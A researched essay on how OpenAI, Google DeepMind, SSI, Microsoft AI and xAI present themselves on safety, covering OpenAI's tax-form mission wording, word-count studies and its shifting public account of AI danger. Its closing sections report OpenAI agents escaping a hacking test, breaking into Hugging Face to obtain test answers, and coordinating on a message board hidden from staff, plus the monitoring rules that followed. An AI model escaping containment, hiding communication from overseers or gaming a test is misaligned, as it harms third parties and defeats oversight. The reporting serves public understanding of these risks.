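# How rival AI labs present themselves on safety: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Safe Superintelligence, Microsoft AI and xAI

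## What a safety brand is and whom it can address

A few companies, known in the industry as frontier labs, train artificial intelligence (AI) models that are at or near the highest level of capability that exists. Nearly all of them say in public that the technology could do serious harm. Some aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most cognitive or economically valuable work. Others speak of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at most tasks. Because the labs sell similar products, customers, employees and politicians have come to tell them apart partly by how each one talks about danger.

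OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015 and says its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models and prefers the word "responsible". Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in 2024 and put safety in the company's name. Microsoft AI, the division under Mustafa Suleyman that trains Microsoft's own models, describes its goal as "humanist superintelligence". Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 and presents its Grok chatbot as "truth-seeking" in contrast to "woke" rivals, a label critics use for models they accuse of putting progressive values before accuracy. Since early 2026, xAI has been part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

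Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has the strongest safety brand and serves as the point of comparison. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, as Nolan reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). They justify building a technology they fear as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier. Lansing quotes this reasoning from Claude's constitution in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (2026). A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic wants a "race to the top on safety", in which labs compete to be the most careful. The company sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file first, commits it to developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".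 Its old allies are divided. The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, signed a joint statement against the company's safety branding and announced it under the title *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

### Brand, framing and counter-positioning

A safety brand is the stable impression a lab tries to give of how it treats the dangers of its technology. Building one takes years of repetition across speeches, product pages and job advertisements. The brand can differ from the lab's reputation, which is what other people believe.

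Labs build a safety brand largely through framing, which means choosing which danger to name, whom to blame for it and what remedy to propose. Suppose a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice. One lab might blame its developers' failure to align the model, meaning to make it pursue what they or its users intend, and call for more research. Another might blame the user and call for tighter access. A third might say that the real danger is overcautious filters and blame its rivals for them.

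Word counts give a rough picture of such choices. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examines 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website from December 2015 to July 2025. In 2024 alone, "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" seven times. These are raw totals, so some of the growth in these counts over the years may only reflect OpenAI publishing more, but that does not explain the gap between the words within a single year. Wilfley and colleagues argue that a leading developer's vocabulary helps shape which risks people notice and whose expertise counts.

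Counter-positioning is a more combative technique, in which a company defines its product against what a rival is accused of. In February 2026 Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials that mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertising into ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called them "clearly dishonest", as Fortune (2026) reported, and wrote that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people". The dispute concerned advertising rather than catastrophic risk, but it was still about which company people could trust, and each side made its case by criticizing the other.

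### What "safe" can mean

A word count doesn't show what OpenAI meant by "safe" in those 687 uses, and specialists don't agree on the meaning either. Participants' definitions at a US National Science Foundation workshop ranged from a car never breaking the speed limit to "bad things do not happen", according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). Five meanings matter for understanding what labs say.

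Catastrophic safety is the prevention of large-scale harm, such as loss of control over AI or its use in weapons. Content safety is the prevention of harmful, offensive or illegal output, which internet companies often call "trust and safety". Sutskever was drawing this contrast when he said that SSI meant "safe" as in nuclear safety. Human control is people's ability to monitor, correct and stop an AI system. It differs from alignment because it matters most when alignment has failed. In its filing, Anthropic warned investors of such a failure, in which its models might end up "operating outside of our intended controls" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

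For a business customer, "safe" often means reliable. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes reliability as "consistent, predictable performance". A bank, for example, wants an assistant that does not invent account balances. In a Futurum Group survey of 820 decision-makers from the first half of 2026 (*Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*), 55% of organisations named reliability and the handling of made-up answers as their top difficulty in adopting generative AI.

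Fairness, finally, means that a system does not treat people worse because of who they are. Labs often include it in "responsible AI", a broad label for developing AI with attention to oversight, fairness, privacy and safety, but they write little about it in their technical documents. *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) counts 184 uses of "safety" and its variants in technical reports from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, 14 of "fair" and none of "equitable" or "human rights".

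A lab can do well on one of these and badly on another. Imagine a chatbot that never insults anyone and refuses every request for obscene material, but will help a determined user build a biological weapon. A content moderator would find almost nothing wrong with it, while someone worried about catastrophe would want it withdrawn immediately. If its answers are always accurate, a business customer will call it reliable, but that accuracy also makes its weapon advice more dangerous. It may be fair, in that it treats every user alike. Its developer may be able to shut it down within seconds, but users would still have the instructions it had already given.

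The chatbot might even count as safe under one technical definition. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes" and applies the term to settings without an adversary. A user who sets out to build a weapon is an adversary, so under this definition the failure is one of security.

The different senses of "safety" do overlap. Weapon instructions are a kind of output, so the filter that blocks slurs may block them too. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) rejects what it calls the "Catastrophic Conception", under which the field deals only or mainly with disasters from future systems, and argues that the best conception draws no sharp line between catastrophic and other harms. That may be good advice for organising a research field, but a reader of company statements still needs the distinction, because a lab that has earned trust in one sense of "safety"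 can easily use it to seem trustworthy in another.

### Six audiences

An audience, as the word is used here, is a group whose decision a message is meant to affect. Frontier labs have six.

| Audience | Decision | Where labs usually reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruits | Whether to join a lab, and whether to stay | Recruiting pages, research papers, founders' essays |
| Investors | Whether to put money in, and at what price | Securities filings, private pitches |
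| Business customers | Which company's model to build into their work | Sales documents, contracts, security certificates |
| Consumers | Which assistant to use, if any | Advertising, app stores, the product itself |
| Governments | What to regulate, and what to buy | Testimony, comments on bills, meetings |
| The wider public | How much AI development to accept, and what to demand of politicians | News interviews, television, social media |

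One person can hold several of these roles. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll which found that more than three-quarters of Americans trust AI only rarely or sometimes, while use keeps climbing. Many of these people must be both consumers who use a chatbot and members of the public who would like someone to restrain the company behind it.

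A safety message also affects different audiences differently. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its safety reputation, according to The State of AI, a trade publication. He quit in September over safety concerns and spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The same reputation matters to investors for commercial reasons. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said he would treat a misbehaving model less as science fiction than as an operational risk that could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation and a loss of trust among business customers.

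### Working out whom a statement is for

Labs seldom say which audience a statement is for, but readers can make a reasonable guess from where the lab said it, the legal consequences if it is false, and which audience it risks offending.

The simplest way to tell whom a safety statement addresses is to look at where it appears. A US nonprofit describes its mission every year on a tax form, which is read by officials and occasionally journalists. A company that wants to sell shares to the public files a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which investors and their lawyers read. A recruiting page is for people looking for a job. A post on X can reach anybody, so its intended audience is the hardest of the four to identify.

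Comparing what a company says in different places is often more informative than reading any one statement. Wilfley and colleagues found some form of the word "ethics" in 3.8% of articles on OpenAI's website, but in 17.2% of the publications that OpenAI wrote or co-wrote, many of them for academics. Papers are longer than web articles and so more likely to contain a stray mention, which means the gap probably overstates the difference in emphasis. The contrast is starker at Musk's companies. In March 2026 he posted that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SpaceX left this out of its prospectus, and an investor group complained about the omission, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. The prospectus does mention Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, whose names are plainly meant to attract users. In it, SpaceX told investors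 that Spicy Mode carries "heightened risks, including reputational harm", according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026).

The legal test is how much liability a false statement would create. An officer signs a nonprofit's tax return under penalty of perjury. Shareholders can sue over a material falsehood or omission in the prospectus for their shares. A promise on a recruiting page to "take safety seriously" carries very little legal risk, mostly because nobody could prove it false. The SEC charged Musk with fraud in 2018 over a post on X about taking his car company Tesla private, but a regulator would have no basis to act on a post about good intentions. The wording of a statement therefore matters as much as where it appears. Aaronson and Moreno point out that responsible AI has no universal definition. The Organisation for Economic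 Co-operation and Development describes it with a list of qualities and the Canadian government describes it as a process, so a lab that calls itself responsible has made no claim a court could easily check.

The State of AI applies this reasoning to Anthropic. It argues that for five years, talk of existential risk required little of the company and helped its brand, whereas a prospectus states under legal liability what management believes could go wrong. The argument has some merit, but liability also pushes companies to say more. A company is better protected if it has listed a danger that later occurs, so lawyers list many. Nolan counted about 94 pages of threats to the business in a filing of roughly 300.

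Readers of those pages reached opposite conclusions. Nolan thought them perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company going public, since Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who has followed the company for years, argued in a close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the company played down the danger and tried to sound as much like a normal business as possible. Both can be right, because the language is extreme for a prospectus but mild for Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

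The test of offence is whom a lab might put off and whether it had anything to lose with them. Economists call a statement cheap talk when a careless company could make it as easily as a careful one. A costly signal is an act whose consequences a careful company can bear and a careless one cannot. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said that he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War declared the company a supply-chain risk, which it is still contesting in court. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warned that its views on safety could bring "political backlash". The government was a valuable customer, and the refusal was evidently not meant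 to please it. An attack on "woke" AI also offends people, but many of them would never have used Grok, so xAI has less to lose with them.

Offence can also be accidental. Gioino compares Amodei with the airlines, which long ago dropped the word "safe" from their advertising because it made passengers think of crashes. She argues that his warnings reassure engineers, safety researchers, business buyers and investors, most of whom were already disposed to trust him. Then Anthropic made a television commercial with a burning house, rows of tombstones and a voice asking whether AI can be trusted. Altman said he had taken it for satire. Gioino thinks ordinary viewers would remember a dystopia that all AI companies, including Anthropic, were bringing about. If she is right, a message that worked on those four groups was wrong for the general public.

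None of the tests can establish intent. Anthropic's sentence about existential risk is in a prospectus, carries legal liability and might frighten off some buyers of the shares, which marks it as a statement for investors. But the same sentence could have come from founders who believe it or from lawyers who wanted to prevent a lawsuit. A company of more than 5,000 people also may not have a single intention. Evidence about motive has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from internal messages disclosed in court and from people who were present.

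## "Safely": the wording of OpenAI's mission

In its 2024 tax return, filed in November 2025, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI said in one sentence that its mission was to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". A year earlier it had used two sentences and promised AI that "safely" benefits humanity. By February 2026 outsiders had noticed that "safely" was missing, and some took this as a sign that OpenAI now cared more about profit than safety.

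### Who reads a charity's tax return

Most US organisations that claim federal tax-exempt status must file a Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year. At the top of the first page, they must briefly describe their mission or most significant activities. *Openai Inc*, an entry in ProPublica's nonprofit database, lists OpenAI's forms for every year from 2016 to 2024.

OpenAI has to send the form to the IRS, to California, where it has its headquarters, and to Delaware, where it is incorporated. Anyone else may inspect it, which is how journalists and academics get it. Donors can also read the mission line in guides such as Charity Navigator's *Openai Inc*. But OpenAI was almost certainly not writing for donors, since the nonprofit reported $4,433 in contributions in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024.

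The programmer and blogger Simon Willison argues in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (2026) that the mission line has "actual legal weight", because the IRS can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission and still deserves its tax exemption. Sam Altman signed the forms for 2023 and 2024 under penalty of perjury, after an audit committee of only independent directors approved them, so the new wording is unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

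Changing the mission line on a tax form does not change a charity's legal purposes, which are set out in its certificate of incorporation. Filers must also report any significant change to their governing documents. In its filing for 2024, OpenAI reported only its change of name from OpenAI Inc. to OpenAI Foundation on 28 October 2025.

### Five edits in nine years

OpenAI first gave the IRS a version of this wording in 2016, when it applied for tax exemption. The Associated Press, which obtained the application, reported that the stated goal was to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI repeated the goal in its first Form 990, for the same year, and added that it wanted to help the world build "safe AI technology", spread the benefits widely and evenly, and "openly share our plans and capabilities along the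 way".

Willison extracted the wording from all nine forms and tracked each edit. OpenAI cut the promise of openness in the 2018 form and "as a whole" after "humanity" in the 2020 form. It made a bigger change in the 2021 form, replacing "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence". It also stopped describing itself as helping the world build safe AI and said it would "develop and responsibly deploy" it. The word "responsibly" is now more closely associated with Google DeepMind. OpenAI added "safely" in the 2022 form, changed nothing in 2023, and deleted almost everything in 2024.

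OpenAI files each form about eleven months after the end of the year it covers. It submitted the 2021 form, which includes the schedule *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022), on 15 November 2022, two weeks before it released ChatGPT. The first form with "safely" covers 2022 and lists ChatGPT among that year's achievements, so OpenAI must have filed it in 2023 or later. OpenAI therefore added the word once it had a famous product and many more people were asking whether that product was safe. Altman signed the second and last form to contain the word on 13 November 2024.

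That history contradicts Gioino's (2026) claim in the Fortune article *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that "safely" was "found in every IRS filing previously". The word was in two of the eight earlier forms, as her year-by-year list confirms. The list also contains six versions of the statement, so it changed five times, not six as the title says. She is right that the 2024 mission statement is the first with no mention of safety, since each of the previous eight referred to "safe AI technology". The phrase that had been in every earlier filing was the one about financial return.

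Here are the last two versions side by side, with the 2023 wording taken from OpenAI's return for that year.

| | 2023 form, signed 13 November 2024 | 2024 form, signed 17 November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's task | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI)" | "ensure that artificial general intelligence" has the effect below |
| Intended effect | "safely benefits humanity" | "benefits all of humanity" |
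| Money | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | Nothing |
| The technology | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Nothing |
| Who gains | Benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" | "all of humanity" |

### Did OpenAI drop safety?

Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed the change. His argument in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* begins with the timing. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional business, with shares and no cap on profits. In October 2025 it reached an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware and split into a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a for-profit company, the OpenAI Group. Altman signed the form with the shorter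 mission 20 days after the nonprofit took its new name. Ebrahim concludes that the changes "explicitly signal" that profit now ranks above the safety of OpenAI's products.

His second argument does not depend on motive. If neither the Foundation's mission nor the Group's mentions safety, he writes, it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it. The restructuring agreement makes this more pressing. It requires the Group's directors to consider only the mission, not financial issues, when they deal with safety and security, yet the mission does not mention safety.

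OpenAI's best defence is that the wording dates from April 2018, when it published a short statement of principles called the Charter. The Charter opens by giving OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". In the next sentence OpenAI says it will try to build "safe and beneficial" AGI itself, but will also count the mission as fulfilled if its work helps others to do so. It goes much further in a section on long-term safety, where it promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. For six tax years OpenAI gave a longer mission on its tax form than in its Charter, and in 2025 it brought the form into line with the Charter.

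This explains where the sentence came from but not why OpenAI moved it when it did. OpenAI also moved only the opening, leaving out the words "safe and beneficial", which come immediately afterwards in the Charter and would have added half a line. Gioino quotes OpenAI as explaining that it had "rephrased our mission" and planned to achieve it mainly by trying to build safe AGI. But OpenAI was already using that wording in 2019, when it announced its first for-profit subsidiary, so the explanation probably refers to that earlier rephrasing and not to the tax form.

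Gioino writes that OpenAI removed all references to safety, which is true of the mission statement but not of the rest of the 2024 form. In describing its activities, OpenAI gave the importance of AI that "safely benefits humanity" as its reason for setting up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. It also reported $7.61 million in grants, of which about $6.26 million went to work labelled as AI safety or "superalignment", OpenAI's term for research on controlling AI much smarter than people. The year before, when the mission statement included "safely", OpenAI labelled only one grant as AI safety research, $333,333 out of $2.64 million, which went to the Center for AI Safety. The nonprofit's grants are tiny compared with the company's budget, and it may have promised some of the 2024 money earlier, so they are weak evidence of OpenAI's overall priorities. They do show that the wording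 of the mission statement is a poor guide to what the nonprofit funded.

A less noticed deletion is better evidence for Ebrahim's side than the loss of "safely", because it removed an explanation of what a legal duty requires. In its return for 2022, the OpenAI nonprofit stated that its affiliates were legally bound to pursue the mission, and that this involved "following uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit", free of profit incentives. In the 2023 form, it still described the affiliates as legally bound but left out the explanation. Altman signed that form in November 2024, around the time of the $6.6 billion funding round and a year before "safely" disappeared. OpenAI did not restore the explanation in the 2024 form.

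Ebrahim's case is weaker on control. He writes that the Foundation, with a 26% stake in the Group, has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control, and Gioino repeats the point. Yet he also reports that the Foundation appoints every member of the Group's board, which gives it far more power than a 26% stake normally would. His better objection is that all but one of the directors sit on both boards, so most of the people who are supposed to supervise the company also run it.

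Removing "safely" doesn't show that OpenAI stopped caring about safety in November 2025. If it did, adding the word in the 2022 form should have shown that OpenAI had come to care more, and few of its critics would describe the months after ChatGPT's release that way. The restructuring almost certainly prompted the rewrite, and it explains particularly well why the clause about money was dropped. OpenAI kept that clause during the six years when investors in its for-profit arm had agreed to limits on their returns. Once those limits were gone, signing a form that included the clause would have been awkward.

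### "Safe" on OpenAI's website

OpenAI cut "safely" from its mission while it was often using "safe" and related words elsewhere. The evidence comes from the study by Wilfley and colleagues cited earlier. Besides the 424 web articles, they reviewed 180 of OpenAI's research publications and kept the 30 that used some form of the word "ethics" and were available through the site. A program reduced words to their base forms and counted 75 concepts, each a group of related terms. "Safe", "safety" and "safely" count as one concept, so the totals don't show how use of the adverb alone changed. The researchers also used software to sort common phrases into themes, and they read the articles about ethics and safety.

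These are their yearly totals for five of the concepts in the web articles.

| Year | Safe | Risk | Responsible | Alignment | Ethics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 13 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | 30 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2019 | 121 | 19 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2021 | 24 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 2022 | 64 | 45 | 5 | 57 | 0 |
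| 2023 | 384 | 203 | 50 | 37 | 1 |
| 2024 | 687 | 386 | 28 | 40 | 7 |
| 2025 (to July) | 322 | 199 | 37 | 18 | 3 |

The roughly elevenfold rise in OpenAI's use of "safe" between 2022 and 2024 doesn't show that its interest in safety grew as much, because raw counts also rise when a company publishes more. The apparent drop in 2025 is unreliable for the same reason, and because the year is incomplete. At the same pace, OpenAI would have used "safe" about 550 times by December, still fewer than in 2024, but it may have been publishing less.

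Comparing words within a year avoids this problem. In 2022 OpenAI used "safe" and "alignment" almost equally often, 64 and 57 times. In 2024 it used "safe" 17 times as often as "alignment". Alignment is a narrower, more technical idea than safety, and OpenAI probably shifted toward the vaguer word in large part because it wrote more for a general audience after ChatGPT.

Word counts can mislead in other ways. Researchers who train AI by trial and error call a system's strategy its "policy", so the word's 143 appearances in 2017 are not good evidence of an early interest in government. The 2019 peak for "safe" is partly due to Safety Gym, a set of software environments that OpenAI released that year. The figures for "ethics" add up to 16, which seems too low, because 16 articles contain the word and the researchers found that five of them used it more than once. The program may have missed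 variants such as "ethical", but a correction of that size would not close a gap of 687 to seven.

The researchers' reading of the texts shows more about how OpenAI uses the word "ethics" than the totals do. Eleven of the 16 articles contain the word only once. The article that uses it most announces a new compliance chief, who had been "Chief Ethics and Compliance Officer" at Uber. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven contained any form of "ethics" in the text. The researchers chose the 30 publications because they contain the word, and 24 of them use it three times or fewer. Two of the three that use it most were collaborations with outside researchers.

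Wilfley and colleagues describe the pattern as ethics-washing. Critics of the technology industry use the term for companies that use ethics to improve their reputation rather than to limit what they do. Such a company publishes its values but bases its decisions on product schedules and partnerships. On this account, companies prefer words like "safety", "trust" and "responsibility" because they sound procedural, whereas talk of justice raises the question of who gains and who loses. Companies assign safety problems to engineers and compliance staff, and people from the communities affected may never hear about them.

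The study supports the part about vocabulary. It doesn't establish ethics-washing, which requires a gap between words and conduct, because it examined only words and leaves the comparison with practice to future work. It also isn't obvious that a company that hardly mentions ethics can be ethics-washing. "Safety-washing" would be a more natural accusation, but proving it would take evidence of what OpenAI did when safety required sacrifices. OpenAI may also have discussed some ethical topics under the heading of safety. Many academics would have described making an image generator's pictures more diverse as a matter of fairness, for example, but OpenAI's 2022 tax form described its technique for doing so as one that "reduces bias and improves safety".

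### What a mission sentence promises, and to whom

The public can do little to enforce a mission statement. Someone harmed by ChatGPT can sue over the product, but generally not because OpenAI has strayed from its mission. Enforcing the mission falls to the IRS, which can withdraw the tax exemption, and to state attorneys general, who supervise charities. The nonprofit also says that its affiliates are legally bound to pursue its mission. All of them can act on the mission's wording, provided that it is precise enough to violate.

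"Safely" was not very precise. OpenAI never defined it on the form, so a regulator who wanted to enforce it would have had to decide whether it meant preventing catastrophes, filtering offensive output or making a reliable product, and how much of that was enough. OpenAI removed the clause about financial return in the same edit, and that clause would have been more useful to a regulator because it was easier to test. A regulator could have read the investors' contracts and asked whether the need to pay investors was influencing decisions.

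The October 2025 agreement contains firmer commitments. According to Ebrahim, it gives a safety committee of the Foundation's board powers that could include halting the release of a product. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said when he announced the deal that "safety will be prioritized". Ebrahim still considers the new mission a failure by the board and by the attorneys general who allowed it, and the wording gives him some grounds. But whether the committee ever stops a release will be much better evidence of how OpenAI treats safety than whether the mission on its tax return includes the word "safely".

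## OpenAI's public account of danger, 2023 to 2026

The danger that OpenAI's leaders stress has changed since 2023, when they warned that superintelligence could escape human control. By the spring of 2026 they were more worried that a few companies would own it. Then in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into another company's systems during a test, and loss of control became the leaders' main concern again.

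### From existential risk to a gentle singularity

OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* on 22 May 2023, six days after Altman testified before the US Senate. It consists mostly of advice to governments. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the "possibility of existential risk" meant the world could not just react to problems as they arose. They wanted the leading labs to coordinate, perhaps by agreeing to cap how fast AI capability grows each year. They thought the most powerful projects would eventually need an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks nuclear sites. They also called for research on how to make a superintelligence safe, which they described as an open question.

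OpenAI's essay "Governance of superintelligence" separates catastrophic safety from content safety more sharply than most company documents do. It proposed an international inspectorate that would work on existential risk and leave each country to decide what an AI may say. It also opposed licences and audits for models below a high capability threshold, and described the risks of the systems then on sale as comparable to those of other internet technologies. The strictest rules it proposed would therefore not have applied to ChatGPT. A threshold makes sense if the worst dangers lie in future systems, but it also let OpenAI call for regulation that would have had little immediate effect on its business.

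They also explained why they were building something they feared. They expected superintelligence to make the world much better, and they thought stopping it would be harder and riskier than it sounds. They argued that because the cost of building it falls every year and more groups are trying, a ban would need something like "a global surveillance regime", which might still fail. Anthropic's founders justify their company with a similar bet.

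A year later Sutskever left, and so did Jan Leike, who had led the superalignment team with him. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). The same article reports that Altman had come to believe the safest course was to release AI to many people early, so that they could get used to it and expose its flaws while the stakes were low. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. If the argument is right, releasing a product is itself a safety measure, and Leike's contrast between safety and products is much weaker. The argument is strongest for flaws that users can see and that do little harm before someone fixes them.

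Altman's optimism peaked in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay he posted on his personal blog in June 2025. He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and predicted that people would adapt to superintelligence much as they had to earlier inventions. He still put solving alignment first among the things left to do, followed by making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any one person, company or country.

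On 6 November 2025, OpenAI published *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) on its website, addressing policymakers and other labs. The company described the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and said that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to align and control them. It added that the whole field might at some point need to slow down. Eleven days later, Altman signed the tax form that no longer contained "safely", but the missing word did not mean that OpenAI had stopped talking about danger.

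### Power in too few hands

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI emphasised a different danger, the concentration of power. In *Our principles*, a statement on OpenAI's website, Altman (2026) described one possible future in which "a small handful of companies" would control superintelligence and another in which people would hold power in a decentralised way. He put "democratization" first among five principles and promised to resist the concentration of power. He also discussed catastrophic harm, mainly in connection with engineered pathogens and cyberattacks, but treated these largely as problems for society to prepare for, under the heading of "resilience". He described OpenAI's early reluctance to release GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as a "misplaced worry".

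Six weeks later, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote *Built for broad benefit* (2026) for an even wider public. The essay opens with electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. They said that concentrated power makes societies fragile and that the future would be safer if many people held some of it. One of their three goals was to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI".

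They argue that superintelligence will give great power to whoever controls it, and that if only a few institutions can use it, they will hold that power. They conclude that putting it in everyone's hands spreads power and makes the world safer. The last step is weak because using a product is different from controlling it. A ChatGPT subscriber can do more than before, but OpenAI still decides how to train the model, what it will refuse to do and whether the service continues. Altman partly anticipated this objection in April when he wrote that democratic processes, and not only AI labs, should settle the key decisions, though he did not describe such a process.

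The argument also suits OpenAI's business unusually well. OpenAI sells a mass-market chatbot, so if scarce access is the main danger, as it argues, its own growth is the remedy. Altman listed the company's heavy spending on computing power and data centres among the things that follow from its belief in "universal prosperity". The argument may still be true, but its convenience is a reason to ask what the two essays offered that OpenAI would not have wanted to do anyway.

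Altman and Pachocki wrote that an international organisation should be able to coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed", an idea that grew out of the 2023 proposal. They also wrote that OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher, and that it expects internally that AI systems may do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. This goal is in tension with their warning about power, because a lab that succeeded would have an advantage that few others could match. They justified the goal by arguing that alignment is itself a hard research problem, and that people will need AI's help to solve it in time.

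### The quarrel with Anthropic

The warning about a handful of companies was also fairly obviously aimed at Anthropic. In February, during the row over Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials, Altman had complained that the company sold an expensive product to the rich. In April, on the podcast *Core Memory*, he accused it of "fear-based marketing". He was talking about Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. He compared the pitch to telling people you have built a bomb and then selling them a shelter.

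Altman returned to the theme in August, when he told the podcaster David Senra that people should "deeply control the future" and that society's choices should steer AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). His remarks were widely believed to refer to Amodei, according to TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future*.

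Anthropic argued that holding Mythos back gave organisations that maintain important software time to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. On that view, the fear about the model was justified. In August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework, and it restricted work on the model. In April Altman had treated this kind of danger as a sales technique, but it was now an official reason for caution at his own company. He could still be right about the marketing, because a company can use a real danger to sell things.

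In September, Amodei also told the UN Security Council that Anthropic believed it had "the best track record in the industry" for preventing these risks (Schulze and Stoddart, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*). He pointed to Anthropic's commitment to embed outside evaluators in the company, "similar to a food inspector" (quoted in EditorDavid, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards*, a Slashdot post). Others can verify this commitment, unlike the claim about Anthropic's record.

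In August, Zahn and O'Callaghan (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests. The difference, they wrote, was that OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed test, whereas the other companies had given their models internet access, deliberately or by mistake. This is a limited point in Anthropic's favour, since accidentally connecting a hacking test to the internet is also a serious failure.

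### Hugging Face and the two pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, and had weakened their usual refusals to see their full ability. The models got out of the test environment and onto the internet. They entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained answers to the test. Hugging Face's staff noticed the intrusion and stopped it.

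OpenAI (2026) told the public about the break-in on 21 July, under a headline about the two companies "partnering" to address a security incident. It called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident", said the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and said it expected such incidents to become more common as models with hacking skills spread. The announcement was frank about the danger, but it was vague about blame and put more weight on what advanced models can now do than on why OpenAI's defences had failed.

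In August, OpenAI told a security conference that the agents had been cooperating for months before the attack by leaving notes on a message board its staff did not know about, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that watching agents' records was "101 of agent monitoring". The independent evaluator METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 that joined the attack. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also complicated OpenAI's first explanation, because the agents seemed to want mainly to learn how the test was scored and less to steal the answers.

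OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training and test run in which models used tools. Under the new rules, monitoring software should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that this would add about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored.

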